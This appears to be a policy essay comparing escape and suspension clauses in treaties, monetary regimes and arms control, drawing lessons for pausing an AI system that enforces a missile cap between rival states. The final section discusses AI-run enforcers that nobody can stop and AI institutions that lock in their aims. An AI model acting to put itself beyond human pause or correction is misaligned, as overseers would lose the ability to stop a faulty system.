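Embeddedness looks the most promising, given the evidence on courts. If domestic law made emergency powers depend on a proper notice, a judge could strike down measures that lacked one. This would help least where judges cannot overrule the government, which is also where Neumayer found that violations increased most. Automatic expiry does not depend on a judge willing to oppose the government, but a parliament that the government controls will vote for every extension.

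### Who holds the government to its notice

Other governments rarely challenge a derogation. They have done so only in Europe, and the Greek junta responded to the best-known challenge by leaving the Council of Europe. Cases brought by individuals take years. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's detentions in 2009, four years after a domestic judgment had led Parliament to replace them. Where the clause restrains governments, it probably does so by giving domestic judges and voters a written statement to compare with the government's actions.

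The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Countries with independent courts and competitive elections tend to treat people better anyway, and they might have behaved just as well in a crisis without filing a notice. The domestic check can also fail, as it did in Altan's case, when lower courts ignored a ruling in his favour by Turkey's Constitutional Court.

Domestic courts and voters would probably do little to stop states from abusing a clause for pausing an AI enforcer. The people harmed by an unjustified pause would live in other countries. Voters at home might even welcome a pause that let their own army build more missiles, much as voters have tolerated emergency powers that applied to foreigners. Few domestic judges would want to overrule their government on defence.

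If one party suspended the AI enforcer, the other parties would have a much stronger reason to read the notice than governments have when a foreign state suspends its own citizens' rights. Rivals could check the suspected fault, the functions being paused and the date they would resume if the notice had to name each of these, and they could respond if the pause went beyond what had been declared. They would need to receive the notice within hours, through a faster channel than the one the United Nations used for Ukraine's derogation.

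*Aksoy* also suggests that both the missile cap and the inspections that reveal hidden missiles would have to be non-derogable.

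## Suspending gold convertibility and leaving currency pegs

Before the First World War, each of the leading economies promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price. Under an escape clause that was not written in any treaty, a government could suspend that promise during a major war, on the understanding that it would restore the old price afterwards. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, call this a contingent rule.

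### Why governments promised to return

The promise was easy to check. An ounce of gold cost $20.67 in the United States from 1837 to 1933, with one long interruption, and about £3.85 in Britain from 1717 to 1931, with two long interruptions.

Governments wanted the exception because wars cost more than they could raise in taxes at short notice. A government that suspended convertibility could pay its bills in paper money and borrow in a currency that was losing value. Investors would lend on reasonable terms only if they trusted it to restore the old gold price later. Suppose a paper pound had fallen to 80 percent of its gold value. An investor who bought a £100 bond was giving up £80 worth of gold, and would get back £100 worth if the old price returned. After the war, the government could instead save a fifth of what it owed by fixing the pound at its lower value, but it would then find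 it harder to borrow for the next war.

In Bordo and Kydland's version of the rule, gold payments stop when a war begins and resume after a fixed delay, the same for every war. Bordo and Schwartz (1994), in *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule*, add that the triggers must be few and easy to recognise. Everyone can see a war, but a financial crisis is a more doubtful trigger because the authorities may have caused it themselves. Pelc's test for trade emergencies takes the source of the emergency into account for the same reason.

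Britain used a narrower suspension in the banking panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866. The government lifted the legal limit on notes the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. The Bank kept paying gold for its notes throughout, and withdrew the extra notes soon afterwards.

Gold convertibility was mainly a national commitment. *Bretton Woods and Its Precursors* (Giovannini 1993) traces the rules to central bank statutes and other domestic laws. Exchange rates stayed fixed because each country had separately fixed its own price of gold. Sweden had the strictest protection. Its parliament could change the gold laws only by passing the same decision twice, with an election in between. When war broke out in 1914, the Swedish central bank suspended convertibility without waiting for either vote.

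### Britain, 1797 to 1821

In February 1797 the British government allowed the Bank of England to stop paying gold for its notes. There had been a run on banks outside London, the Bank's gold was running out, and France was threatening to invade. People expected the suspension to last a few months, but it lasted 24 years.

The Bank of England helped finance the war with France by lending to the government, and the pound fell against other currencies. In 1810 the Bullion Report blamed the Bank for issuing too many notes and recommended a return to gold at the old price within two years. The government refused to do this during the war, but hardly anyone in Parliament or the press proposed giving up the old price.

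After the war ended in 1815, the authorities set 1816 and then 1818 as the date for resuming gold payments, but each time the Bank asked for a postponement because the exchange rate was unfavourable. In 1819 Parliament passed a timetable for resuming payments in stages from February 1820 and in full by May 1823. The Bank was paying in full by 1821.

Raising the pound to its old value meant reducing the money supply, and prices fell. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers suffered most and campaigned for a lower parity (the official value of the pound in gold), but Britain returned to gold at the old parity.

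Bordo and Kydland regard the postponements after 1815 as departures from the rule, but Bordo and Schwartz count the whole 24 years, including a period of adjustment after the war, as a proper use of the escape clause. Nobody had said beforehand how long the adjustment should take, so it is hard to say which view is right.

### The United States, 1862 to 1879

The United States suspended convertibility in 1862, during the Civil War, and issued paper notes called greenbacks. The laws that created them implied that the notes would eventually be convertible into gold but gave no date.

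In 1866, a year after the Civil War ended, Congress began withdrawing greenbacks from circulation to prepare for a return to gold. Prices fell, the public protested, and Congress repealed the law in 1868. For the next seven years it alternated between shrinking and expanding the supply of greenbacks. In 1875 an outgoing Republican Congress voted, by a majority of one, to resume gold payments on 1 January 1879. The following year Rutherford Hayes, who supported the return to gold, won the presidency by a single electoral vote. Gold payments resumed on the planned date at the prewar price, almost 14 years after the war.

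Investors seem to have been calmer than the politicians. Bordo and Kydland cite the economist Charles Calomiris, who found that bonds payable in greenbacks yielded less than bonds payable in gold. That makes sense only if investors expected greenbacks to rise in value. In most half-years from 1869, his estimates of the expected rise were close to the actual rise. One reason may be that Congress guaranteed in 1869 to repay the principal of its bonds in gold, so the government had less to gain from abandoning the old gold price.

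### Twenty-one countries compared

Bordo and Schwartz studied the monetary history of 21 countries, which they divide into a core of four (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) and a periphery of 17. No core country broke the rule between 1880 and 1914, and neither did several peripheral countries, including Australia, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries.

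Suspensions were frequent elsewhere, and many had nothing to do with a major war. Argentina was off gold for 24 of the 50 years from 1865 to 1914, usually after its government had overspent. Chile returned to gold in 1895 at a lower parity. It left again three years later, after rumours of war with Argentina caused a run on its banks, and stayed off until 1925. Spain gave up convertibility in 1883 to avoid falling prices and never restored it.

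Several factors probably explain why the core did better. Its governments ran smaller deficits on average and had less need to print money. Britain earned a great deal from being the centre of the system, and would have lost much of that by breaking its promise. European central banks also lent to one another in crises, as in 1890 and 1907. Latin American countries depended on exports such as coffee, nitrate and copper, whose prices could collapse for reasons outside their control. Bordo and Schwartz are careful about cause and effect, since keeping the promise may have made an economy more stable, but a stable economy also made the promise easier to keep.

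No foreign government punished a country that stayed off gold. Lenders were supposed to impose the penalty, but the evidence that they did is mixed. British investment in Argentina fell after each suspension, but it recovered strongly between 1886 and 1889, while Argentine money was still inconvertible. The United States raised more in London on average during its suspension than in the years just after it returned to gold. Investors also cared about other things, such as how fast the economy was growing.

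### Britain's return in 1925 and exit in 1931

Britain effectively suspended convertibility again in 1914. In 1918 an official committee recommended returning to gold at the prewar exchange rate, and from 1920 the Bank of England pushed prices down to make this possible. In April 1925 Winston Churchill, then the finance minister, announced the return at that rate, about $4.87 to the pound. John Maynard Keynes was the best-known opponent of the rate, but most other critics objected only to the painful policies needed to reach it.

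Britain's 1925 return to gold took the same form as its 1821 return. Each came several years after a long war, at the old gold price despite falling prices. But Britain stayed on gold for 93 years after 1821 and for only six after 1925. In 1931 the government cut social services to defend the pound, but in September it abandoned gold, let the pound fall, and did not go back.

France and Germany returned to gold in the 1920s at lower parities, so investors had seen major countries break the rule that a country restores its old parity after a suspension. According to Bordo and Schwartz, investors between the wars no longer trusted a suspension to be temporary and would have moved their money abroad, so governments could not safely use the escape clause.

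Returning to the old terms also becomes harder the longer a suspension lasts, and the same would be true of a missile cap. A state might have to dismantle a few missiles to comply again after a six-month pause in enforcement, but hundreds after ten years, and by then its government would probably ask for a higher cap instead.

### Bretton Woods

In 1944 the wartime allies met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and wrote a currency escape clause into an international agreement. The United States would peg the dollar to gold, and other members would in practice peg their currencies to the dollar. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), a member could propose changing its parity only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the Articles did not define. The IMF's powers over a proposed change depended on the combined size of that change and any earlier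 ones.

| Total change from the original parity | What the IMF could do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 percent | It could not object |
| Up to a further 10 percent | It could object, but had to answer within 72 hours if the member asked |
| More than that | It could object, and could take longer to decide |

The IMF had to agree if it considered the change necessary, and could not object to the domestic policies behind the request. A member that went ahead despite a valid objection normally lost access to the IMF's money.

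Giovannini shows that the drafters deliberately loosened the clause. An earlier American plan would have required three-quarters of the members' votes for any change. The economist Edwin Kemmerer, a critic of the final version, pointed out that a government could create its own disequilibrium by overspending and printing money. Harry White, the chief American drafter, replied that people in Britain still remembered the cuts of 1931. He did not want governments to use an international agreement as cover for unpopular policies at home.

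Unlike the gold standard, Bretton Woods did not require a country that devalued to return to its old parity, so the clause in effect allowed the country to revise its obligation permanently rather than suspend it.

Governments ignored the procedure in some of the first cases. France devalued in January 1948 without the IMF's authorisation, and in September 1949 Britain devalued by more than it had told the IMF it would. After that, the larger economies rarely used the clause. Bordo's *The Bretton Woods International Monetary System* lists the only parity changes among ten leading industrial countries between 1949 and 1967: Canada let its currency float in 1950, France devalued in 1957 and 1958, and Germany and the Netherlands made small upward changes in 1961. Governments avoided changes because they feared losing prestige and setting off devaluations elsewhere, and because they knew that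 even a hint of a change would lead speculators to sell the currency. Countries with high inflation, such as Argentina, devalued more often.

Britain's 1967 devaluation shows how damaging the delay could be. By October 1964 the country was importing far more than it could pay for and its reserves were falling fast, but the new Labour government refused to devalue. Over the next three years it took a $4 billion rescue loan, taxed imports, restricted investment abroad and imposed severe austerity. It devalued by 14.3 percent on 18 November 1967, when another $3 billion of support proved too little. Bordo cites the economist Harry Johnson's argument that devaluing in 1964 might have prevented the run on gold and the dollar in 1968. The United States stopped converting dollars into gold in August 1971, and by 1973 the system of fixed parities had collapsed.

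### The European Exchange Rate Mechanism

Members of the European Community built a similar system in 1979, the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM). Most members kept their currencies within 2.25 percent of agreed central rates. If two currencies reached the limit against each other, both central banks had to buy and sell without limit to keep them within the band. A government that could not hold its rate could ask for a realignment, which the members negotiated together.

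Members of the European Monetary System agreed on eleven realignments of their exchange rates between 1979 and January 1987. Most were modest, and controls on moving money abroad limited what speculators could gain by anticipating them. Governments then removed the controls and all but stopped realigning because they wanted to look ready for a single currency. As at Bretton Woods, the provision for realignment had fallen out of use by the time governments most needed it.

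Germany also had a private escape clause. Unlimited support for weak currencies could force its central bank, the Bundesbank, to create enough marks to cause inflation. In November 1978 the bank's president, Otmar Emminger, wrote to the German government that the bank expected to be free to stop intervening if the other members would not realign exchange rates and the mark's stability was in danger. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt accepted this. The exception was not in the ERM agreement, so the other members were relying on a promise of support that Germany had already qualified.

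In 1992 the cost of reunification kept German interest rates high, and countries in recession had to match them to hold their exchange rates against the mark. In June Danish voters rejected the treaty to create the single currency, and investors began to doubt the plan. Italy devalued the lira in mid-September, and the Bundesbank reportedly relied on the 1978 understanding to limit its support. On 16 September Britain spent billions of pounds of reserves, raised its main interest rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15 percent. That evening it suspended its membership of the Exchange Rate Mechanism. Italy also suspended its membership and rejoined in 1996 at a lower exchange rate, but Britain never rejoined.

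### How an escape clause can bring on a crisis

Italy's poor public finances gave investors good reason to distrust the lira, but speculators also broke pegs that had looked sustainable. Obstfeld (1994) argues in *The Logic of Currency Crises* that such a crisis can happen simply because people expect it.

Suppose that a peg costs a government 4 to defend when markets expect it to hold. If markets expect a devaluation, lenders demand higher interest to compensate. This makes mortgages and government debt more expensive, and raises the cost of defending the peg to 14. The government will devalue if that costs it less than defending the peg.

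| Political cost of devaluing | If markets expect the peg to hold | If markets expect a devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | It devalues | It devalues |
| 10 | It holds | It devalues |
| 20 | It holds | It holds |

At a cost of 10, whichever outcome markets expect is the one that happens. An escape clause that makes devaluing more respectable, and so lowers its cost from 20 to 10, therefore exposes a sound peg to attack. A speculator who borrows and sells £100 million gains about £10 million if the pound falls by a tenth, and may lose only £1 million in interest if it does not. The bet is worth making if the chance of a devaluation is better than one in eleven.

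Obstfeld's earlier warning about escape clauses rests on a model in which workers set their wages before they know whether the government will devalue. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages, which raises unemployment and makes the government more willing to devalue. In one of his examples, the same clause, with the same political penalty for using it, can lead to either of two stable outcomes.

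| Arrangement | Chance of devaluation in each period | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Escape clause, calm expectations | 13.5 percent | 1.90 |
| Peg that nobody can change | None | 2.16 |
| Escape clause, nervous expectations | 44.6 percent | 2.65 |

The lowest loss any policy could achieve is zero. On these figures, the clause is better than an unchangeable peg only if the calm outcome is about twice as likely as the nervous one. Unemployment is also higher under nervous expectations when the government does not devalue. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well around 1990.

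In an older model of currency crises, published by Paul Krugman in 1979, the government creates too much money and will eventually run out of reserves, so speculators only hasten an inevitable collapse. Obstfeld concedes that economists have rightly been suspicious of finance ministers who blame speculators for their own mistakes. But he objects that rich countries can borrow reserves, so running out of them cannot explain the events of 1992 and 1993. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in any particular case, because a peg with some real weakness is also the easiest to attack.

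The gold standard's clause was less exposed to this danger because its main trigger was war, which speculators could not cause. If they expected the old parity to return, a fall in the pound was also a reason to buy. During the financial scares of 1890 and 1907, private money flowed into London. Under Bretton Woods and the ERM, by contrast, a devaluation was normally permanent, so speculators who had bet on it could keep their gains.

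States could make a similar run on an AI enforcer. If each expected the others to get the enforcer paused soon, each might start preparing to build missiles so as not to fall behind. The preparations would set off more alarms and disputed findings, which would strengthen the case for a pause. A suspension trigger based on general loss of confidence in the system would be the most vulnerable to such a run. States' fears would be less likely to cause a specific technical fault, though a state could still sabotage the system.

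### Europe's fiscal escape clauses

When eleven European countries adopted the euro in 1999, they gave up the ability to devalue against one another. They still needed some flexibility in a crisis, and much of it now comes from escape clauses in the European Union's budget rules, the Stability and Growth Pact. The pact is meant to keep each government's deficit below 3 percent of GDP and its debt below 60 percent.

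The EU activated its general escape clause for all members in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Commission planned to end it after 2022, then extended it for a year because of the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. The clause ended at the close of 2023, but governments did not return to quite the same obligations because the EU adopted revised rules in April 2024. Enforcement had resumed by that July, when the EU opened deficit procedures against seven countries.

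A separate national escape clause lets a single country exceed its agreed spending path in exceptional circumstances outside its control. Euronews (2025) reported its first use, for defence. The country must apply, the Commission checks that its debt will remain sustainable in the medium term, and the member governments vote on the request in the Council. The extra defence spending may reach 1.5 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028.

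*Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* (Heimberger 2026) reported that eighteen countries were using the clause by October 2026. Heimberger noted that highly indebted Italy had stayed out and that Portugal was making little use of the clause, and suggested that such countries feared harsher cuts later. The clause relaxes only the spending path, and the extra money still counts towards a country's deficit. However, Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) reported that Italy had already applied in September, and finance ministers approved its request on 9 November (Di Capua 2026).

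Since June 2026 the clause has also covered some measures to reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, up to 0.3 percent of GDP a year. This spending has to fit under the existing ceiling of 1.5 percent, and the end date has not changed. But a government can still exempt payments made after 2028 if it signed the defence contract before then. States pausing an AI enforcer would need the opposite rule, so that a government could not order hundreds of missiles on the last day of the pause and claim that they were exempt from the cap.

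The main test will come in 2029, when governments that used the clause to hire soldiers will still have to pay them. Heimberger expects pressure to raise taxes or cut other spending, especially social protection. The Russian news outlet RBC reported in November 2026 that the Commission forecasts deficits across the EU will reach 3.8 percent of GDP by 2028. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, has called compliance "imperative" for the credibility of the rules (The Brussels Times 2026). If Russia still looks threatening in 2028, governments will be able to justify an extension by citing the same emergency as in 2025.

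## Suspension and withdrawal in arms treaties

Arms treaties usually let a state withdraw but do not let it suspend. The main reason is probably that a government could use a suspension to acquire weapons, or knowledge of how to make them, that it will never fully give up. By contrast, a government that overspends under a budget escape clause can cut its spending later.

If a treaty banning nuclear weapons let a member suspend its duties for a year, the member could spend that year extracting plutonium and testing a bomb. It could dismantle the bomb afterwards, but its engineers would still know how to build one, and its neighbours could not be sure that it had handed over all the plutonium. Exporters harmed by a year of steel tariffs, by contrast, can calculate their losses.

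Irreversibility only partly explains why treaties allow withdrawal but not suspension, since a state that withdraws can build the same bomb. The effect on the other parties also matters. When a state withdraws, its rivals know that it no longer accepts the limits, so they can respond. A state that suspends is still a party, may expect the others to keep to their limits, and leaves them unsure when it will return to its own. Withdrawal clauses also require notice, which gives the others some time to negotiate or prepare.

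### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Article X lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council, and must describe the events. The clause is self-judging, so in practice a member has to do little more than explain its decision and wait. Many later arms treaties use similar wording.

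North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty, suspected that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to inspect two more sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and bias among the inspectors. The Security Council called on it to reconsider. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea announced after talks with the United States that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

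Article X does not mention suspending a notice. North Korea claimed that it now had a special status, neither fully in the treaty nor out of it, and limited inspections accordingly. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production. That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier.

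One objection is that the 1993 notice lapsed when North Korea chose to stay, so it had to wait another three months and did not leave until April 2003. Others argue that it never gave a proper explanation, or that a state already violating the treaty cannot escape responsibility by leaving, in which case it may still be a member. The parties have never settled the question. At a meeting in spring 2003, the chairman took custody of North Korea's nameplate to avoid a decision, and later conferences have avoided the issue too. In October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal.

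The three months' notice would not have bought much time. North Korea said in October 2003 that it had finished reprocessing about 8,000 spent fuel rods, within months of expelling the inspectors. By outside estimates, the rods held enough plutonium for roughly half a dozen bombs. The danger of a lapse depends on how long it lasts relative to the time a state needs to do something irreversible. If a missile takes six months to build, a two-week pause in policing a missile cap might be tolerable, but a one-year pause would not be.

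### Russia's suspension of New START

The New START Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Either side could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty had no suspension clause.

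By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications about their weapons, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). In one type of inspection, the host declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the visitors then chose a missile to check.

New START contained a small escape clause, which let a party temporarily exempt a facility from inspection. Both sides had stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities, saying that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors away. The United States replied that the clause covered only specific problems at specific facilities. In November, Russia also postponed a meeting of the joint commission that handled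 disputes.

Verification had therefore largely stopped before President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) describes the announcement as merely confirming existing Russian policy.

The Russian Foreign Ministry gave two legal grounds. It claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, arguing that American hostility over Ukraine contradicted the mutual trust described in the preamble. It also claimed a material breach, saying the United States had removed more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count by renaming them or converting them in ways Russia could not verify. The United States denied this.

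The claim of a breach was the stronger ground, at least on paper, since the Vienna Convention lets the injured party suspend a two-party treaty. But the ministry made Russia's return depend on "general de-escalation" rather than on the Americans dealing with the converted launchers. That condition was so broad that Russia could always say the United States had not met it.

Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the United States did the same.

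| Part of the arrangement | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Promised to observe them | Continued to observe them |
| Inspections | Refused them from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas from June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data on forces | Stopped in 2023 | Withheld the data from March 2023, but published its totals in May |
| Notices of changes in weapons' status or location | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
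| Flight data from missile tests | Refused to discuss an exchange | Stopped providing it |
| Notices of missile launches, under a separate 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Continued |

The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the Russian suspension legally invalid. It described the American steps as countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that a state may take to push another back into compliance, provided they are proportionate and reversible. Both governments stopped most of the same activities, but only Russia claimed to have suspended the treaty.

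It is hard to know whether Russia stayed within the limits. In its last declaration, in September 2022, it reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but not the warheads on each missile. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. It said inspections would have reduced the doubt but not removed it.

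This is the closest arms-control precedent for pausing an enforcer while the obligations stay in force. For three years the two largest nuclear powers seem to have roughly kept to a cap without inspectors, relying on their own satellites and intelligence. But neither had much to gain from a few extra warheads, and American estimates of Russian forces rested on an increasingly outdated declaration. A rival with a far smaller arsenal, or one that could build quickly in secret, might have shown less restraint. *Expiration of New START*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues instead that the suspension had in practice ended the treaty in 2023.

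New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so it would have expired in February 2026 in any case. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides observe the limits for at least another year. According to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), the United States never formally replied. In January President Donald Trump told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires" (quoted in NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*).

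New START ended on 5 February. Russia declared that neither side was still bound, but the following week its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did (Al Jazeera, *Russia says it will stick to limits of expired nuclear treaty*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal deal to take no drastic steps for six months.

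On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and that negotiations on new limits have not begun.

### Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban

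Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Article 20 lets them withdraw on six months' notice. But if a state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. Armies use mines mainly in wars, so the ban would have little effect if states could leave it during a war.

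President Volodymyr Zelensky's decree of 29 June 2025 referred to withdrawal from the Convention. Parliament instead passed a law on 15 July suspending it, with 299 of the 334 members present voting in favour. According to an explanatory note to the bill, Ukraine shared the Convention's principles and intended to comply again once the military threat had ended.

The notice that the United Nations circulated is a single sentence. It suspends the Convention from 17 July, the day before Ukraine sent the notice, "in accordance with the provisions of the Vienna Convention". It cites no article and gives no reason or end date. Ukraine's notices extending its human-rights derogations are also short, but they include more detail.

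Ukraine's draft law relied on Article 62, the rule on fundamental change of circumstances. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2025) sets out Ukraine's reasoning. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. Ukraine says that it relied on that promise when it joined the mine ban, and that Russia's invasion destroyed an essential basis of its consent.

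The security case is easier to follow. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, present it in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). Russia never joined the Convention. Its minefields had helped to stall a Ukrainian offensive, so Ukrainians did not believe campaigners who called mines ineffective. Any land that Russia captured would be full of unrecorded mines anyway. Zavorotko and Plotnikov add that Ukraine asked the Convention's members in 2016 and 2018 to address attacks by a non-member and got no response. Ukraine cut its stockpile from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, while fighting continued in its east.

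Critics reply that the Convention was written for exactly this situation. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic concede that Ukraine may not have imagined a war on this scale, but argue that it could have foreseen some war and had accepted a ban that applies in every war. They also cite a legal commentary according to which Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the outbreak of hostilities from Article 62. Mines that Ukraine lays could also injure its own civilians for decades, long after any suspension had ended.

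Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, disagrees with part of this in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). In his reading, the test under Article 62 is whether a state actually foresaw the change, regardless of whether it could have. He thinks Ukraine has an arguable but very uncertain case, because no international tribunal has upheld such a claim since the Vienna Convention took effect. But even a good case would not have allowed Ukraine to suspend the treaty immediately, without first consulting the other parties.

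Kolb also considers the argument that a state entitled to withdraw must be entitled to the lesser step of suspending. This argument would not help Ukraine, because suspension would be subject to the same condition as withdrawal and could not begin until the war ended.

The critics seem to have the better legal argument, because Article 20 shows that the drafters considered states at war and decided to hold them to the ban. But that argument does not resolve the security concern of a government that believes it needs mines to survive.

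Belgium, Austria and Switzerland formally objected on 17 October, and Norway and Colombia followed. Most of the Convention's more than 160 members did not formally object, but the members reached a common position at their meeting in Geneva that December. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) affirms that the Convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". It calls on Ukraine to engage further and invites it to a dialogue. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* welcomes the finding and argues that the opposite result would have given states a way to set aside their obligations in wartime.

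The members had no power to enforce this finding, and Ukraine is not on the list of states that attended. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (June 2026) cited several signs that Ukrainian forces were using anti-personnel mines and that people in Ukraine were making them, although the scale was unclear. Ukraine had also not filed its annual report. Some of the evidence of mine use dates from 2024, before the suspension, so, as with New START, the announcement may partly have formalized what the state was already doing.

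### The five states that left

Five of Ukraine's allies used the lawful procedure to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. None of them was at war, so each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, the last being Poland's on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest exit from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

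Lebanon, by contrast, joined the Convention in 2026 despite a conflict on its own territory, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) praised it for joining. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the Convention now has 162 members and that the allies on NATO's eastern flank are planning to lay mines again.

The members regretted the five withdrawals but accepted them as an exercise of sovereignty, and the Convention no longer stops those states from laying mines. Yet the other members told Ukraine, which was under attack and promised to come back, that its suspension was unlawful. This result is rather perverse, because the five states that left were at peace and made no such promise.

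The withdrawals had advantages for the other members, who got six months' warning and know exactly which states are still bound, whereas Ukraine's position is disputed. But the bar on wartime withdrawal may encourage early exits, because a government that fears an invasion has to leave before it happens. Kolb worries that the same rule could discourage states from joining such treaties.

### Improvised pauses

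North Korea, Russia and Ukraine each declared a suspension that their treaties did not provide for, and each set its own condition for ending it. None has returned to full compliance. In 2007, Russia also suspended a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. It never returned to full compliance with that treaty and formally left it in 2023.

These cases are few and all involve war or deep hostility, so a formal suspension clause might not have changed much. Russia stretched the one narrow exemption that New START gave it. A clause that let states suspend a mine ban during wars, or a missile cap whenever relations worsened, would remove most of the restraint that either provides.

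Keeping a missile cap binding while an AI enforcer is paused would partly answer the objection from irreversibility, but a state could still build missiles secretly during the pause. Its rivals would need another way to monitor it, and experience with New START suggests that satellites would detect a large build-up more easily than a small one.

States could still improvise a pause if a treaty had no suspension clause. Russia could stop inspections by refusing to admit the inspectors. Refusing to cooperate would not stop an AI enforcer that already held a state's deposits. A government that thought the enforcer had gone badly wrong, and had no lawful way to pause it, might instead try to jam its sensors or attack its data centres.

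## Exit and override terms in proposals for AI agreements and AI enforcers

A government would have less reason to attack a faulty AI enforcer if it could lawfully pause the enforcer. None of the proposals discussed here sets conditions for a pause during which the states' duties continue, though other proposals may. Several explain how a state could leave an agreement or how the parties could change it, and some describe switches that would shut down AI hardware.

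Some proposals would have AI enforce an agreement about something else, such as a cap on missiles, while others would have people enforce an agreement about AI, such as a limit on how powerful new systems may be. In the first case, stopping the AI enforcer would leave the missiles unmonitored. In an agreement to limit AI, stopping AI systems is usually the aim, and the counterpart to a faulty AI enforcer would be an inspection agency that had gone wrong.

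### An enforcer that rivals build together

The case for a shared AI enforcer is that it could help rivals avoid war. Because war is destructive, two rivals can almost always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, if they can trust each other to keep it. An AI system with enough weapons to punish whichever side cheated could replace that trust, if both sides were confident that it would follow fixed rules.

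Such a settlement might well become permanent. Once rivals had all accepted its terms, each might prefer to put military power out of reach for good rather than leave the balance of power open to a later challenge.

This is a better argument for a permanent agreement than for an enforcer that nobody can stop. Rivals want to be certain the other side will not rearm, but they have no reason to want a system that keeps acting on a mistake. Even careful inspection could not rule out mistakes, because engineers cannot reliably predict an AI model's behaviour from its weights, the numbers set during training.

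*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes an impartial military that the United States and China could build to enforce a deal between them. AI systems would run the military, and it would be strong enough to deter either country from breaking the deal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any task as well as a person.)

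The essay points out that a world police force run by people would be worth capturing. AI systems that both sides had designed could in principle have motives that are tamper-proof and easy to verify. A pause button would bring back part of the danger of capture, since a state that gained control of the button could disable the force just before an attack.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) how an institution run by AI could pursue the same aims for millions of years. It could store its aims digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. When it faced an unfamiliar or important decision, it could consult a fresh copy of the original AI system, which would have had no chance to drift. It could also ask many slightly different copies and follow the majority.

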